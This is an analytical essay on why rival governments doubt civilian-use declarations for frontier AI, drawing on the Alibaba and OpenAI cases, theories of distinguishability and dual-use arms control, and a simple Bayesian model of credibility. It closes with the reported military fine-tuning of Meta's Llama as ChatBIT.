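# Military-Civil Fusion and the Credibility of Civilian-Use Claims for Frontier AI

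## What a civilian-use declaration says

A civilian-use declaration is a statement by a company or government that it develops a technology for civilian purposes and not for its country's armed forces. Companies and governments now make such statements about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Rival governments tend to disbelieve these statements when the developer has ties to its own country's military. In 2026, a Chinese company and an American company made statements that show this problem from both sides.

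Alibaba began as an online retailer and now also develops AI. Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist* counts its Qwen models among China's leading ones. On 8 June 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) put the company on its list of "Chinese military companies". Alibaba said in a statement carried by Ynetnews that it was neither "a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and then sued. According to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, the company maintains that it builds its products for retail, logistics and enterprise technology, not for defence or intelligence.

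Military-civil fusion (MCF) is China's national strategy of joining its civilian and defence industries so that each serves the other. According to Asia Times's summary, the US State Department accused China in an August 2025 report of using the strategy to acquire American technology through civilian channels and divert it to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, does not claim to be a purely civilian supplier. In February 2026 it agreed to deploy its models in classified military settings, under a contract that lets the Pentagon use them "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It declared three limits at the same time: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the "social credit" kind.

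Alibaba and OpenAI both made intended-use declarations, which state what an AI system is for and which uses its developer rules out. Alibaba rules out all military use, so its statement is a civilian-use declaration in the strict sense. OpenAI accepts a military customer but rules out particular uses.

Much of the disbelief comes from structural ties, meaning lasting links between a developer and a military through law, ownership, party control, funding, contracts, staff or shared infrastructure. OpenAI's contract is one such tie, and so are the security-cleared engineers it assigns to the work. Past jobs also count. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, was most recently deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).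 These ties don't prove that either company is lying, but they give a rival a reason to question their claims.

### Why anyone proposes declarations of purpose

Arms control has mostly worked on weapons that rivals could see. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the 1970s, each used its own satellites to check the other. The naval treaty of 1922 had no inspection clause, perhaps because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives both examples and explains why AI fits this pattern badly. A "smart" bomb may look exactly like a "dumb" one because the difference lies in the software. A state that passed an inspection could also update the software after the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build more missiles.

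Counting also fails because AI is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Developers can adapt one general-purpose model to very different jobs through further training. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) lists summarising intelligence, selecting targets, labelling satellite imagery and automating cyber operations among the military ones. Even a rival who learned how many copies of a model a country ran would not know what they were for, because possession of a language model, unlike possession of a missile, reveals very little about its purpose.

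Governments generally judge an adversary by its capabilities and its intentions. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that capabilities become harder to judge as military power moves into software. Governments then rely more on judging intentions, and so on what the adversary says about them. The same study also allows that AI tools for intelligence analysis could make military power easier to observe. Such tools might well help with forces in the field, but it is less clear how they would help with a model on a server that civilian and military users access through the same interface.

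CNAS considers it untenable to ban military AI outright, which would make civilian-use declarations unnecessary, and compares such a ban to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Limits would have to apply to particular uses, and a limit on use is a statement about purpose. This approach has some historical support. In CNAS's reading, early bans on new weapons do better when they address what a weapon is intended to do than when they fix technical details, which change. The example is the ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently. The precedent is encouraging, but armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

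Declarations of purpose are a kind of confidence-building measure (CBM), a step states take to reduce mutual suspicion without a binding arms limit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes CBMs from arms limits by their use of transparency and cooperation instead of agreed reductions. A state can take such a step alone, with one other state, or with many. For example, Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine, under a Cold War arrangement. Shoker and colleagues cite this as reassurance at a tense moment.

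CBMs appeal to governments at present because they ask for little. They need hardly any trust to begin with, and in the American case no vote in Congress. A state can also withdraw one to protest against a rival's conduct. The UN's disarmament research institute has explored which of them might suit AI, in UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023). Shoker and colleagues want AI companies at the table as well, alongside the defence ministries that used to handle such matters by themselves. (Two of the four worked at OpenAI when they wrote this, so they were in part arguing for a seat for their employer, but it is difficult to see who else could describe the models.)

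Rivals want civilian-use declarations about AI because they cannot tell from the software how its owner plans to use it. For the same reason, they cannot easily detect a false declaration, which makes lying easier.

### Four claims in one sentence

"We build this model for civilian use" sounds like a single claim. A rival who relies on it is in fact relying on four:

1. Use: nobody uses the system for military purposes now.
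2. Intent: the developer does not mean it for such purposes.
3. Control: the developer can keep others, including its own government, from using it that way.
4. Durability: all of this will remain so.

Claims about use, intent, control and durability each require different evidence. A leaked contract or a captured drone could refute a claim about present use. Plans, budgets and internal messages can provide evidence of intent. Control depends on who can legally compel the developer to hand the model over, and whether the developer could technically stop a user who already has it. A developer that releases an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it, has given up most of that control, even if its plans are peaceful. No document from today can establish durability, because it concerns the future. A developer can at most offer an arrangement that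 would make a change of course slow, costly or visible.

Alibaba's public denial is mainly about use and intent. Its statement that it builds products for retail and logistics describes their design, but armies also need logistics. In its court petition, described in AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), Alibaba addresses control by citing its independent board and its lack of any military licence. It also argues that every company operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the industry ministry. This may be a fair answer to the charge that Alibaba is an affiliate of that ministry, but it does not show a rival what Alibaba could refuse if the state asked for help.

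OpenAI's account of its contract, by contrast, is largely about control. The company supplies the models only through the cloud, not on military devices, runs its own safety filters, and keeps cleared staff "in the loop". It argues that these measures together let it verify that nobody crosses its limits. Its remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. The contract also refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, which OpenAI takes to mean that a later, looser law would not loosen the contract.

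The text of such a declaration can nonetheless change quickly. OpenAI added stricter wording on surveillance within days of announcing the deal. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, the company wrote that how it implements its commitments "may evolve as AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards change". That is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but a foreign defence planner will read it as notice that the company is not making the durability claim.

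Suppose a company called Northquay trains a general-purpose model and sells it to ports and shipping lines, all of them civilian, which use it to plan the movement of cargo. Its founders dislike military work, and a foreign spy who read every company email would find no plans for any. When Northquay announces that its model is for civilian use only, its claims about use and intent are both true.

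Northquay's country, however, has a law that allows the defence ministry to take over commercial logistics software in an emergency. Eight months later, the ministry invokes the law in a crisis. The navy uses the model to load and route troop ships, which is so similar to its civilian task that it needs no retraining. Durability fails at this point. Control had already failed on the day of the announcement, because the law was in force then, although the failure only became visible in the crisis.

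Suppose instead that no crisis comes, but Northquay runs short of money and its new owners sign a contract with the navy. The company had control throughout and changed its mind, so only the durability claim turns out false. Both versions end in diversion, the later military use of something declared civilian, with or without the developer's consent. Nobody lied in either version. The spy read all the relevant emails but learned nothing about the risk that mattered, which came from a statute in the first version and from the company's finances in the second.

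One could object that by this standard nothing is civilian, since states have always been able to requisition private property. CNAS points out that the railways, merchant steamships and trucks of the industrial age could also carry troops. The objection is valid up to a point, so a rival should treat control and durability as matters of degree, judging how quickly the army could take over a system, how useful the system would then be, and whether outsiders would notice. Copying a model is harder to notice than requisitioning a merchant fleet, because the ships disappear from their usual ports while the original model keeps running for the same customers.

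### Who declares, and whom the declaration binds

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, so their promises about those weapons concerned their own property. Private companies are building frontier AI, a contrast that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. The party that knows most about an AI system is therefore often not the party with the power to commandeer it, so it matters a great deal which of them makes a civilian-use declaration.

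A company can bind its own staff, and it can bind its customers by contract, backed by whatever technical controls it keeps, but it cannot bind its government as lawmaker. OpenAI openly accepts this in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which says the role of companies is to help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". Its principles leave hard choices over force and privacy to governments that answer to their publics and respect the rule of law, and they do not categorically exclude offensive military operations. A company that resists its government may also suffer for it. In March 2026, the Trump administration declared Anthropic, another American developer, a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on government use of its AI.

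It also matters who a company makes its promise to. OpenAI's surveillance clause protects "U.S. persons and nationals". It does not protect the Chinese government, which is not a party to the contract and could not enforce any other clause either. Alibaba is addressing an American court and American business partners because it wants to be removed from a list. Neither company wrote its statement to reassure a foreign general staff, even if one reads it.

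A ministry can bind the people and agencies under it. For example, the Pentagon affirmed to OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This does not cover the CIA, which is outside the Pentagon. A ministry can also usually change its own policies, and a new minister may want to do so.

A state's declaration can cover the most actors, since a state can direct its ministries and, through legislation, its companies. Only a state can make the control claim binding on itself, by giving up or restricting its power to requisition. The United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and China put forward its own AI initiative that October. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a more ambitious hypothetical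 scenario in which the American and Chinese heads of state jointly renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

The lack of a court to enforce such a promise may matter less than it seems. CNAS finds that the legal status of past agreements had little or no bearing on whether they held. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War, and they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which restricts exports useful for chemical weapons. In CNAS's account, states held back mostly because they feared the other side would respond in kind, and a state can only respond to a breach it notices.

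A state that makes such a promise still depends on its developers to carry it out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could assure adversaries that its powerful AI would not threaten their existence, raises the possibility of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. It adds that present training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend. The model might therefore not do what a government and a company had promised, even if both were sincere and agreed on the wording.

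## How ties to the state and the army turn into disbelief

Taiwan has long dominated the supply of advanced computer chips, but this troubles the United States less than China's technological rise does. The technology is much the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference. In his Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Brian Kot (2025) looks for an explanation in how a country ties its companies to the state and the armed forces.

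Kot's central term is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Earlier writers, including Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, treated it mainly as a property of the technology. Kot agrees that the technology matters but adds that distinguishability also depends on the company and the country. In his account, a government worried about diversion wants to know what a technology can do, who has it, and what kind of state the owner operates under.

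A company's closeness to the army and the state's power to steer it both matter, but a company can have one without the other. A state-owned enterprise could make only washing machines while a private contractor makes only artillery, although in China the state owns most prominent defence firms.

A suspicious government can blacklist companies with ties to the state or the army one at a time. This works poorly if firms habitually hide their military customers or state backing, because a blacklisted firm can reopen under another name and buy what it needs before investigators catch up. Once a government thinks such concealment is normal in a country, it bases its judgment on the country rather than the individual company.

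Kot's indicators for companies and countries fall into two groups:

| | Ties to the state | Ties to the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Company | State ownership; party organisations, state-influenced boards and veto rights; subsidies and cheap loans; executives from government | Defence contracts and joint projects; executives with a military past; membership of defence research groups; military-linked shareholders |
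| Country | Planning and industrial policy; state shareholders across the economy; laws that oblige firms to support state aims; agencies able to interfere in commercial deals | A national strategy and a body to run it; civilian technology entering military use; military firms and technology entering civilian markets |

### Two sources of ambiguity

Kot's first column covers state-business relations, or how far private interests are subordinate to the state's aims. A firm that depends on the state will find it hard to refuse when officials want its technology. Kot describes the range using two ideal types from the study of capitalism. In a liberal market economy, firms raise money on global capital markets and answer mostly to shareholders seeking a return. In a "state-permeated" economy, national banks lend cheaply to favoured firms, people close to the state control the large ones, and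 officials and managers cooperate through loyalty and trust as much as through contracts.

The size of a state's shareholding is a poor guide to its influence. China's internet regulator has only a 1% stake in the main Chinese entity of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. This "golden share" still let the regulator name a board member, who can reportedly veto even decisions about which content appears.

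The second column is civil-military integration, or how far a country's civilian and defence industries are interwoven, including shared technologies, factories and staff. A rival can worry about this even if nobody is under pressure. An army that routinely buys from commercial suppliers can acquire a civilian company's advance through ordinary trade. Kot calls this movement "spin-on".

In "spin-off", defence enterprises reorganise as commercial firms, and outsiders struggle to tell the new business from the old one. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which comes from the Chinese defence industry, formed joint ventures and signed supply deals with companies such as IBM, HP and Cisco. In 2005 one of its institutes formed a joint venture with Harris, an American defence contractor. The venture reportedly made military-grade field switches, among other equipment, for Chinese and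 Russian users.

Kot explains the effect of all this through the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes another state less safe. If military and civilian uses look alike, an aggressive state can pass off a military programme as a civilian one, and a peaceful state has no good way to show that it is not doing this. A frightened rival may then treat the civilian technology as if it were already military, and either race to get ahead in it or try to hold the other side back.

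Kot's theory implies that American export controls will be stricter when China's companies look more subordinate to the state or its civilian and defence industries look more integrated. He finds that this has broadly held since the 1990s, with controls loosening as Chinese firms seemed to gain independence and tightening as Xi Jinping drew them back towards the state.

### What one case can show

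Brian Kot became curious about the logic of the new American restrictions while working at think tanks in Washington, according to *Brian Kot wins Sara Norton Prize*, published by Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. He wondered whether they rested on sound strategic reasoning "or something else", a question his evidence does not quite settle.

Kot's evidence covers only how the United States saw China. He acknowledges that he cannot say whether the pattern holds for other rivals, and that he does not study how China sees American companies. His two measures may also be linked. He traces China's distinguishability mainly through English-language sources, because he wants to know how English-speaking analysts saw the country, and he uses the strictness of American export controls to gauge how threatened Washington felt. Analysts and officials in the same city could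 easily have changed their minds together, for reasons that had little to do with what was happening inside Chinese companies.

Export controls also serve purposes other than security. When the first Trump administration put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, the main reason it gave was that Huawei had violated American sanctions on Iran. Kot thinks a wish to pressure China in trade negotiations also influenced the decision.

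Hostility is a more serious problem for the theory, and Kot raises it himself. A government that already sees a country as an enemy may restrict trade with it and also decide that its civilian industry is really military. The government's judgment about distinguishability would then be a result of its fear, not the cause. Washington may be relaxed about Taiwan's chips simply because Taiwan is a friend.

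The best test would compare two periods of equal hostility, one in which outsiders could easily tell Chinese firms from the army and one in which they could not. If the controls differed, distinguishability would have mattered by itself. Kot doubts that history offers such a pair. He also thinks that hostility and distinguishability cannot be fully separated, because fear makes officials look for ties between companies and the army, and the ties they find make the fear more convincing. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

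Kot's other main caveat is that the contrast between "liberal" and "state" capitalism may be false. Governments in liberal economies also create markets, regulate them and take part in them. Tools that look gentle can also steer firms very effectively. For example, a state that controls credit may have more power over a company through lending than through orders. Kot even considers whether American worries about China's political economy reflect how Americans see themselves, as leaders of a free world, more than they reflect China.

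The contrast is no more reliable on the military side. Kot cites Tai Ming Cheung's finding that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation more deeply than China does. A national strategy for integration, the table's first military indicator for a country, can therefore mislead. It may mean that a state has joined its civilian and defence industries, or that they were so far apart that the state felt it had to bring them together.

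For these reasons, Kot treats distinguishability as an interpretation rather than a material fact. His indicators are a useful list of what makes Washington suspicious, but they are much less reliable for predicting diversion, since a company could have every tie in the table and never supply an army.

### Doubting sincerity and doubting durability

A rival who doubts a developer's claims about use and intent thinks the developer is lying. Even a rival who believes those claims may expect the army to get the model eventually, if they doubt that the developer can keep control of the model or that the commitment to civilian use will last.

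Political scientists make a similar division when they explain wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states fight when some bargain would nearly always leave both sides better off. He gave two main answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit credibly to a bargain that both prefer. Fearon adds in a note that states could commit to use weapons only for defence if they did not live under anarchy, where no authority above them can enforce promises. A promise to keep an AI model civilian faces the same obstacle.

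Powell (2006) also separates problems of information from problems of commitment, and points out that private information causes trouble only if the party holding it has a reason to misrepresent it. AI developers often have such a reason. A company that wants to buy foreign chips or get off a blacklist gains by calling itself civilian, whether or not it is.

A small model shows how doubts about sincerity and durability combine. It is only an illustration, does not come from Kot or Fearon, and uses invented numbers. Let s be the chance that a developer is sincere once it has declared its system civilian. "Sincere" means that there is no military use now and that the developer plans none. Let d be the chance of later diversion even if the developer is sincere. The claim holds only if the developer is sincere and no diversion follows:

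Probability that the claim holds = s × (1 − d)

Suppose that the rival starts with no opinion and gives the developer a 0.5 chance of being sincere. Sincere developers make the declaration 95% of the time, with a few staying silent so as not to annoy their own government. Insincere developers make it 90% of the time, because it costs them almost nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

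s = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The declaration raises the rival's estimate by about one percentage point. If d is 0.4, the probability that the claim holds is about 0.51 × 0.6, or 0.31.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, half sincerely intend their AI for civilian use only. Of these, 475 declare that intention, as do 450 of the 500 insincere developers, so the rival hears 925 identical statements. The AI of 190 of the 475 sincere developers is later diverted to military use, which leaves 285 true claims out of 925.

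Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up. Fearon notes that cheap talk can affect some kinds of bargaining, and that states that deal with each other repeatedly may be able to build reputations. But it achieves little in this example because honest and dishonest developers say almost the same things.

### The ceiling

Suppose the developer could prove its honesty completely, so that s rose to 1. The probability that the claim holds would still be only 0.6. In general, that probability cannot exceed 1 − d, however convincing the developer is. The estimate of the spy who read Northquay's email was already close to that limit.

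The ceiling helps explain some American reactions to Chinese companies. Members of Congress questioned Huawei in 2012 and TikTok in 2023 about their ties to the Chinese state, and in Kot's account no answer seemed able to calm their fears. Some of their doubt was about sincerity, since the House committee found that Huawei had not given clear and complete information about its structure and its relations with the government and army. But even a completely honest executive can raise only s. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, was talking about d when he said that in China "there's really no distinction between private companies and the state". If he was right, an executive's honesty does very little to make the company's assurances credible.

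Better evidence helps, up to the ceiling. A developer could back its declaration with a step that would cost a dishonest company a lot, such as giving up a valuable military contract. If only 20% of insincere developers would take that step, compared with 95% of sincere ones, s rises to about 0.83. With d still at 0.4, the probability that the claim holds is about 0.50. If the country also restricts its own power to take over the model, and d falls to 0.1, that probability rises to about 0.74.

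| Situation | s | d | Claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration alone | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Less risk of diversion, no new evidence of sincerity | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Strong evidence of sincerity, same risk of diversion | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Both improvements | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

Each improvement achieves little without the other, and the developer cannot make both alone because its government has the power to requisition its model.

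The figure of 0.83 is also rather high, because costly steps deter sincere developers too, particularly poor ones. If only 60% of sincere developers could afford this step, s would be 0.75.

Kot's indicators affect different parts of the calculation. A record of defence contracts lowers a rival's initial estimate of the chance that the company is sincere. If that estimate were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same strong evidence would raise s only to about 0.54. Subordination to the state raises d because the company cannot easily refuse a request. Civil-military integration also raises d because the army may not need to ask.

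### How sure a rival needs to be

Whether 0.74 is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let C1 be the harm from believing a false claim, for example if a defence planner discovered in wartime that the enemy was using its "civilian" model to run supply lines. Let C2 be the harm from rejecting a true claim, for example through lost trade or an unnecessary arms race.

If the claim holds with probability q, believing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C1, while rejecting it has an expected cost of q × C2. Believing is the cheaper choice when (1 − q) × C1 is less than q × C2, which rearranges to:

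q > C1 / (C1 + C2)

A rival who thinks misplaced trust would be nine times as harmful as misplaced suspicion needs a probability above 0.9. Even the best case in the table falls well short. When d is 0.1, the probability cannot exceed 0.9, so the claim would fail even if the rival were certain that the developer was honest. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold drops to 0.5 and a probability of 0.74 passes comfortably. That probability is enough for any rival who thinks misplaced trust would be less than about 2.9 times as harmful as misplaced suspicion.

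A rival can therefore reject an honest declaration without being irrational or accusing anyone of lying. But not every rejection is carefully calculated. Nobody can measure C1 precisely, and an official who wants to reject a claim can always imagine a worse war. A trade ministry and a defence ministry in the same government could see the same evidence, agree on s and d, and still reach opposite conclusions because they count different losses.

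### Degrees, time and reactions

In this model, a civilian-use claim either holds or fails, but military use comes in degrees. An army that uses a language model to write its canteen menus, for example, gains little military capability from it. A more detailed model would weight each use by the harm it could do.

States have tried to draw such distinctions before. Kot recalls the 1909 Declaration of London, which sorted wartime cargo into goods used only for war, goods with both military and peaceful uses, and goods unlikely to have any military use. Governments dropped these categories as soon as the First World War began, because in a total war any extra resource seemed to help the enemy's army. Such distinctions may therefore matter little in the crisis that a planner fears most, even if they matter a good deal in peacetime.

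The value of d also depends on how far ahead the rival looks. A 0.4 chance of diversion over five years corresponds to a steady risk of just under 10% a year, which gives a 0.64 chance over ten years. A declaration good enough for a short agreement may therefore be useless for a long one.

People may also not learn from evidence in the orderly way that Bayes' rule assumes. According to *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, distrust may lead policymakers to dismiss the other side's cooperative signals, and states with compatible goals often fail to cooperate because they misread each other's motives. Leaders may also encourage distrust of a foreign enemy to strengthen their position at home. An honest step that demands sacrifice from a developer could then change nothing, because officials would dismiss it as deception.

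The model's biggest omission is probably the effect of the rival's disbelief on the developer and its country. The model holds d constant while the rival decides whether to believe a claim, but a rival that rejects a claim usually acts on that decision. It may, for instance, restrict exports. Kot points out that the other side must then interpret the restrictions, which could be meant to protect technology or to cripple a competitor. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) describes a similar problem over Taiwan. The United States and China both argue that relations have worsened because the old arrangement has come under stress, and each blames the other for that stress.

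A company that loses its foreign customers after making an honest declaration has less to lose by working for its own army. If that raises d from 0.1 back to 0.4, the chance that its claim holds falls from 0.74 to 0.50. The rival will probably take the company's first military contract as proof that its disbelief was justified from the start.

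## Why a general-purpose model gives a rival little to check

A rival who doubts a developer's word can look for independent evidence, but how much exists varies by technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They studied arms control agreements, which require more than a civilian-use declaration does, but both are worth little to a rival who cannot tell military from civilian activity.

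Vaynman and Volpe argue that an arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to catch the other cheating, but not so much that it reveals where the other is weak. They treat detection and disclosure as separate problems and trace each to a feature of the technology.

### Detection and disclosure

Detection depends on distinguishability, the term that Kot extended to companies and countries. Vaynman and Volpe judge a technology by four attributes:

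- Physical properties: a warship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, while a biological agent is microscopic and may have peaceful uses too.
- Development pathway: if the military version needs its own equipment and production methods, a state will struggle to build it under cover of a civilian programme.
- Doctrine and deployment: by the 1970s the superpowers launched space rockets from well-known open sites but kept many missiles in underground silos.
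- Speed of conversion: the longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a military one, the more time other states have to notice.

They weigh the four against each other and settle on a single score, high or low.

How much an inspection reveals depends on technology integration, meaning how widely armed forces and civilian industries use the technology. (Kot's civil-military integration describes a country, not a technology.) Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones may also discover weaknesses that military drones share, learn what the factory could build in wartime, and pick up trade secrets. Nuclear plants carry less of this risk because they are separate from most other military and economic activity. A state can open one to inspectors without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft.

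To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Five of these changed character over time, so the list covers 29 episodes.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Technology integration | Episodes | What states achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles and on strategic weapons in orbit |
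| Disclosure constraint | High | High | 16 | Agreements in every episode, though victors imposed three of them on defeated powers |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Dead zone | Low | High | 5 | No agreements on cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 or space weapons since 1970; a biological weapons treaty without verification |

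Vaynman and Volpe score 23 episodes as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as counting against it. That is a remarkably good result for a theory of international politics, but one pair of cases suggests some caution. They score both chemical weapons and modern biological weapons as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, with few military uses and many civilian ones, yet they put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the detection-constraint zone. This happens to match the results, since the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological treaty has none. Politics also played a part. Talks on verifying the biological treaty failed partly over commercial secrecy, biodefence and export controls, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

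The technologies that changed zones are more persuasive evidence, because the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had found the main Soviet launch facilities, but the space programme used the same boosters and sites as the missile force. Washington wanted inspectors on the ground, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites and a shared fear of nuclear war surely helped, but American intelligence emphasised the physical differences between space rockets and missiles in a 1971 estimate.

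A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the late 1970s both superpowers were building such craft. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that it would "not be used as an ASAT system in any respect", in effect a declaration of intended use, but they could not devise a way for the Soviets to verify it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian activity in space.

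AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, production equipment and anything else that can't be a weapon or a platform by itself. They scored semiconductors and high-performance computers as examples of the excluded technologies, and rated both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Including such technologies would have made the theory look stronger than it is, because states had little to gain from limiting them anyway.

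*Dual Use Deception* ends by predicting "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control AI, because military AI is likely to look like civilian AI from outside, with any sign of its purpose buried in the code. To tell them apart, a rival would need access to a system's inner workings, and a state that used similar systems throughout its army and economy would refuse. The paper extrapolates this prediction from other technologies and does not examine an AI negotiation. It suggests limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done. A related 2024 talk at Stanford's security studies centre, summarised in CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), also proposed looking at how AI changes existing weapon platforms, because states have a better chance of governing those.

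### Following one model through four stages

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies distinguishability to foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who was at OpenAI, argues that military and civilian purposes are easier to tell apart at some points in a model's development than at others, so he examines inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment separately. Northquay, the invented company whose model plans cargo movements for ports and shipping lines, can illustrate what a foreign analyst might see at each stage.

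The inputs are data, algorithms and computing power. Training a frontier model takes so much electricity and cooling that satellites and other sensors could probably detect it, and a burst of hiring would be another clue. The analyst could learn that Northquay was training a large model. But the same chips can run a climate model or a war simulation, so Hickey rates the distinguishability of computing power as only low to medium. He rates data as low because developers first train models on broad collections of material. He rates algorithms as very low. The finished model is also a relatively small file, so a transfer to the navy would be easy to hide.

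The analyst could learn more about capabilities by buying a subscription. Tests might show that the model can reroute forty ships around a closed canal while saving fuel, but that skill would be as useful to a navy as to a shipping line. Hickey expects distinguishability to fall as models become more general, because a limited system can reassure a rival by what it cannot do. In 2009, for instance, Vladimir Putin welcomed American plans to deploy the Aegis missile defence system, which would have been of little use against Russian missiles. Northquay's model has no such visible limit. The analyst also cannot test a version the company has never released.

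At the third stage, a developer combines the model with other software, data and sometimes hardware to do a particular job. It may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. One of Hickey's examples is logistics, where a company that fine-tunes a model for commercial supply chains has done much of the work for military ones. The fine-tuning data would help the analyst more than anything from the earlier stages, because it might include port timetables, which suggest merchant shipping, or loading plans for landing craft, which suggest a navy. But the data is on Northquay's servers, where the analyst can't see it. And in the crisis described earlier, the navy used the model without retraining it, so there was no such data to find.

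Hickey's last stage is deployment, where he treats the carryover from civilian progress to military strength as a conversion rate. If an improvement of x percent in civilian capability brings an improvement of y percent in military capability, the rate is y/x, and a rate close to 1 means that the two are hard to tell apart. In 2024 he considered the rate low, because models were too unreliable for many military tasks and armies had hardly begun to adopt them. For planning ship movements, though, it would have been near 1 from the start. The overall rate has probably risen since 2024, given that OpenAI now supplies models for classified work, but it is mostly a metaphor because neither civilian nor military capability has an agreed unit.

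Deployment also leaves records of customers, contracts and terms of use. Before the crisis, however, the analyst who checked them would have found only ports and shipping lines.

Northquay could offer to let foreign inspectors in. They would want to see usage logs, fine-tuning data and perhaps the model itself. The logs would reveal who was shipping what and where, which customers might consider a trade secret. Anyone with enough access to check the model's parameters might also be able to copy them. If Northquay rented space in a large data centre, the inspectors could end up next to another company's systems, or the army's. Because of this disclosure problem, Northquay may have good reasons to refuse inspection even if it has nothing military to hide.

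### What open weights change

If Northquay made its model open-weight, its customer list would no longer show who was using it. Anyone could download the model, remove its safeguards and run it on a private network. Northquay could forbid military use in its licence, but would have no reliable way to know who had broken the terms.

Meta has already had this problem with its Llama models. It calls them "open source", but Fortune (2024) noted that they clearly do not meet the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, so "open-weight" is more accurate. In late 2024, Meta's terms prohibited using the models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

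Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Reuters, 1 November 2024) that people linked to the PLA had used Llama anyway. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had described the work in a June 2024 paper. They fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for questions and dialogue on military subjects. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. They wrote that they would later explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making.

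It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers claimed that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. They also didn't say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, however, Cheung (2024) judged that ChatBIT appeared to succeed in demonstrations of intelligence work and mission support.

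The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called this a drop in the ocean next to the trillions of tokens (small pieces of text) used to train most such models. Her doubts about the result may be justified, but the comparison is a little misleading because Meta had already done the expensive general training. The researchers were adding a specialism, which takes far less data.

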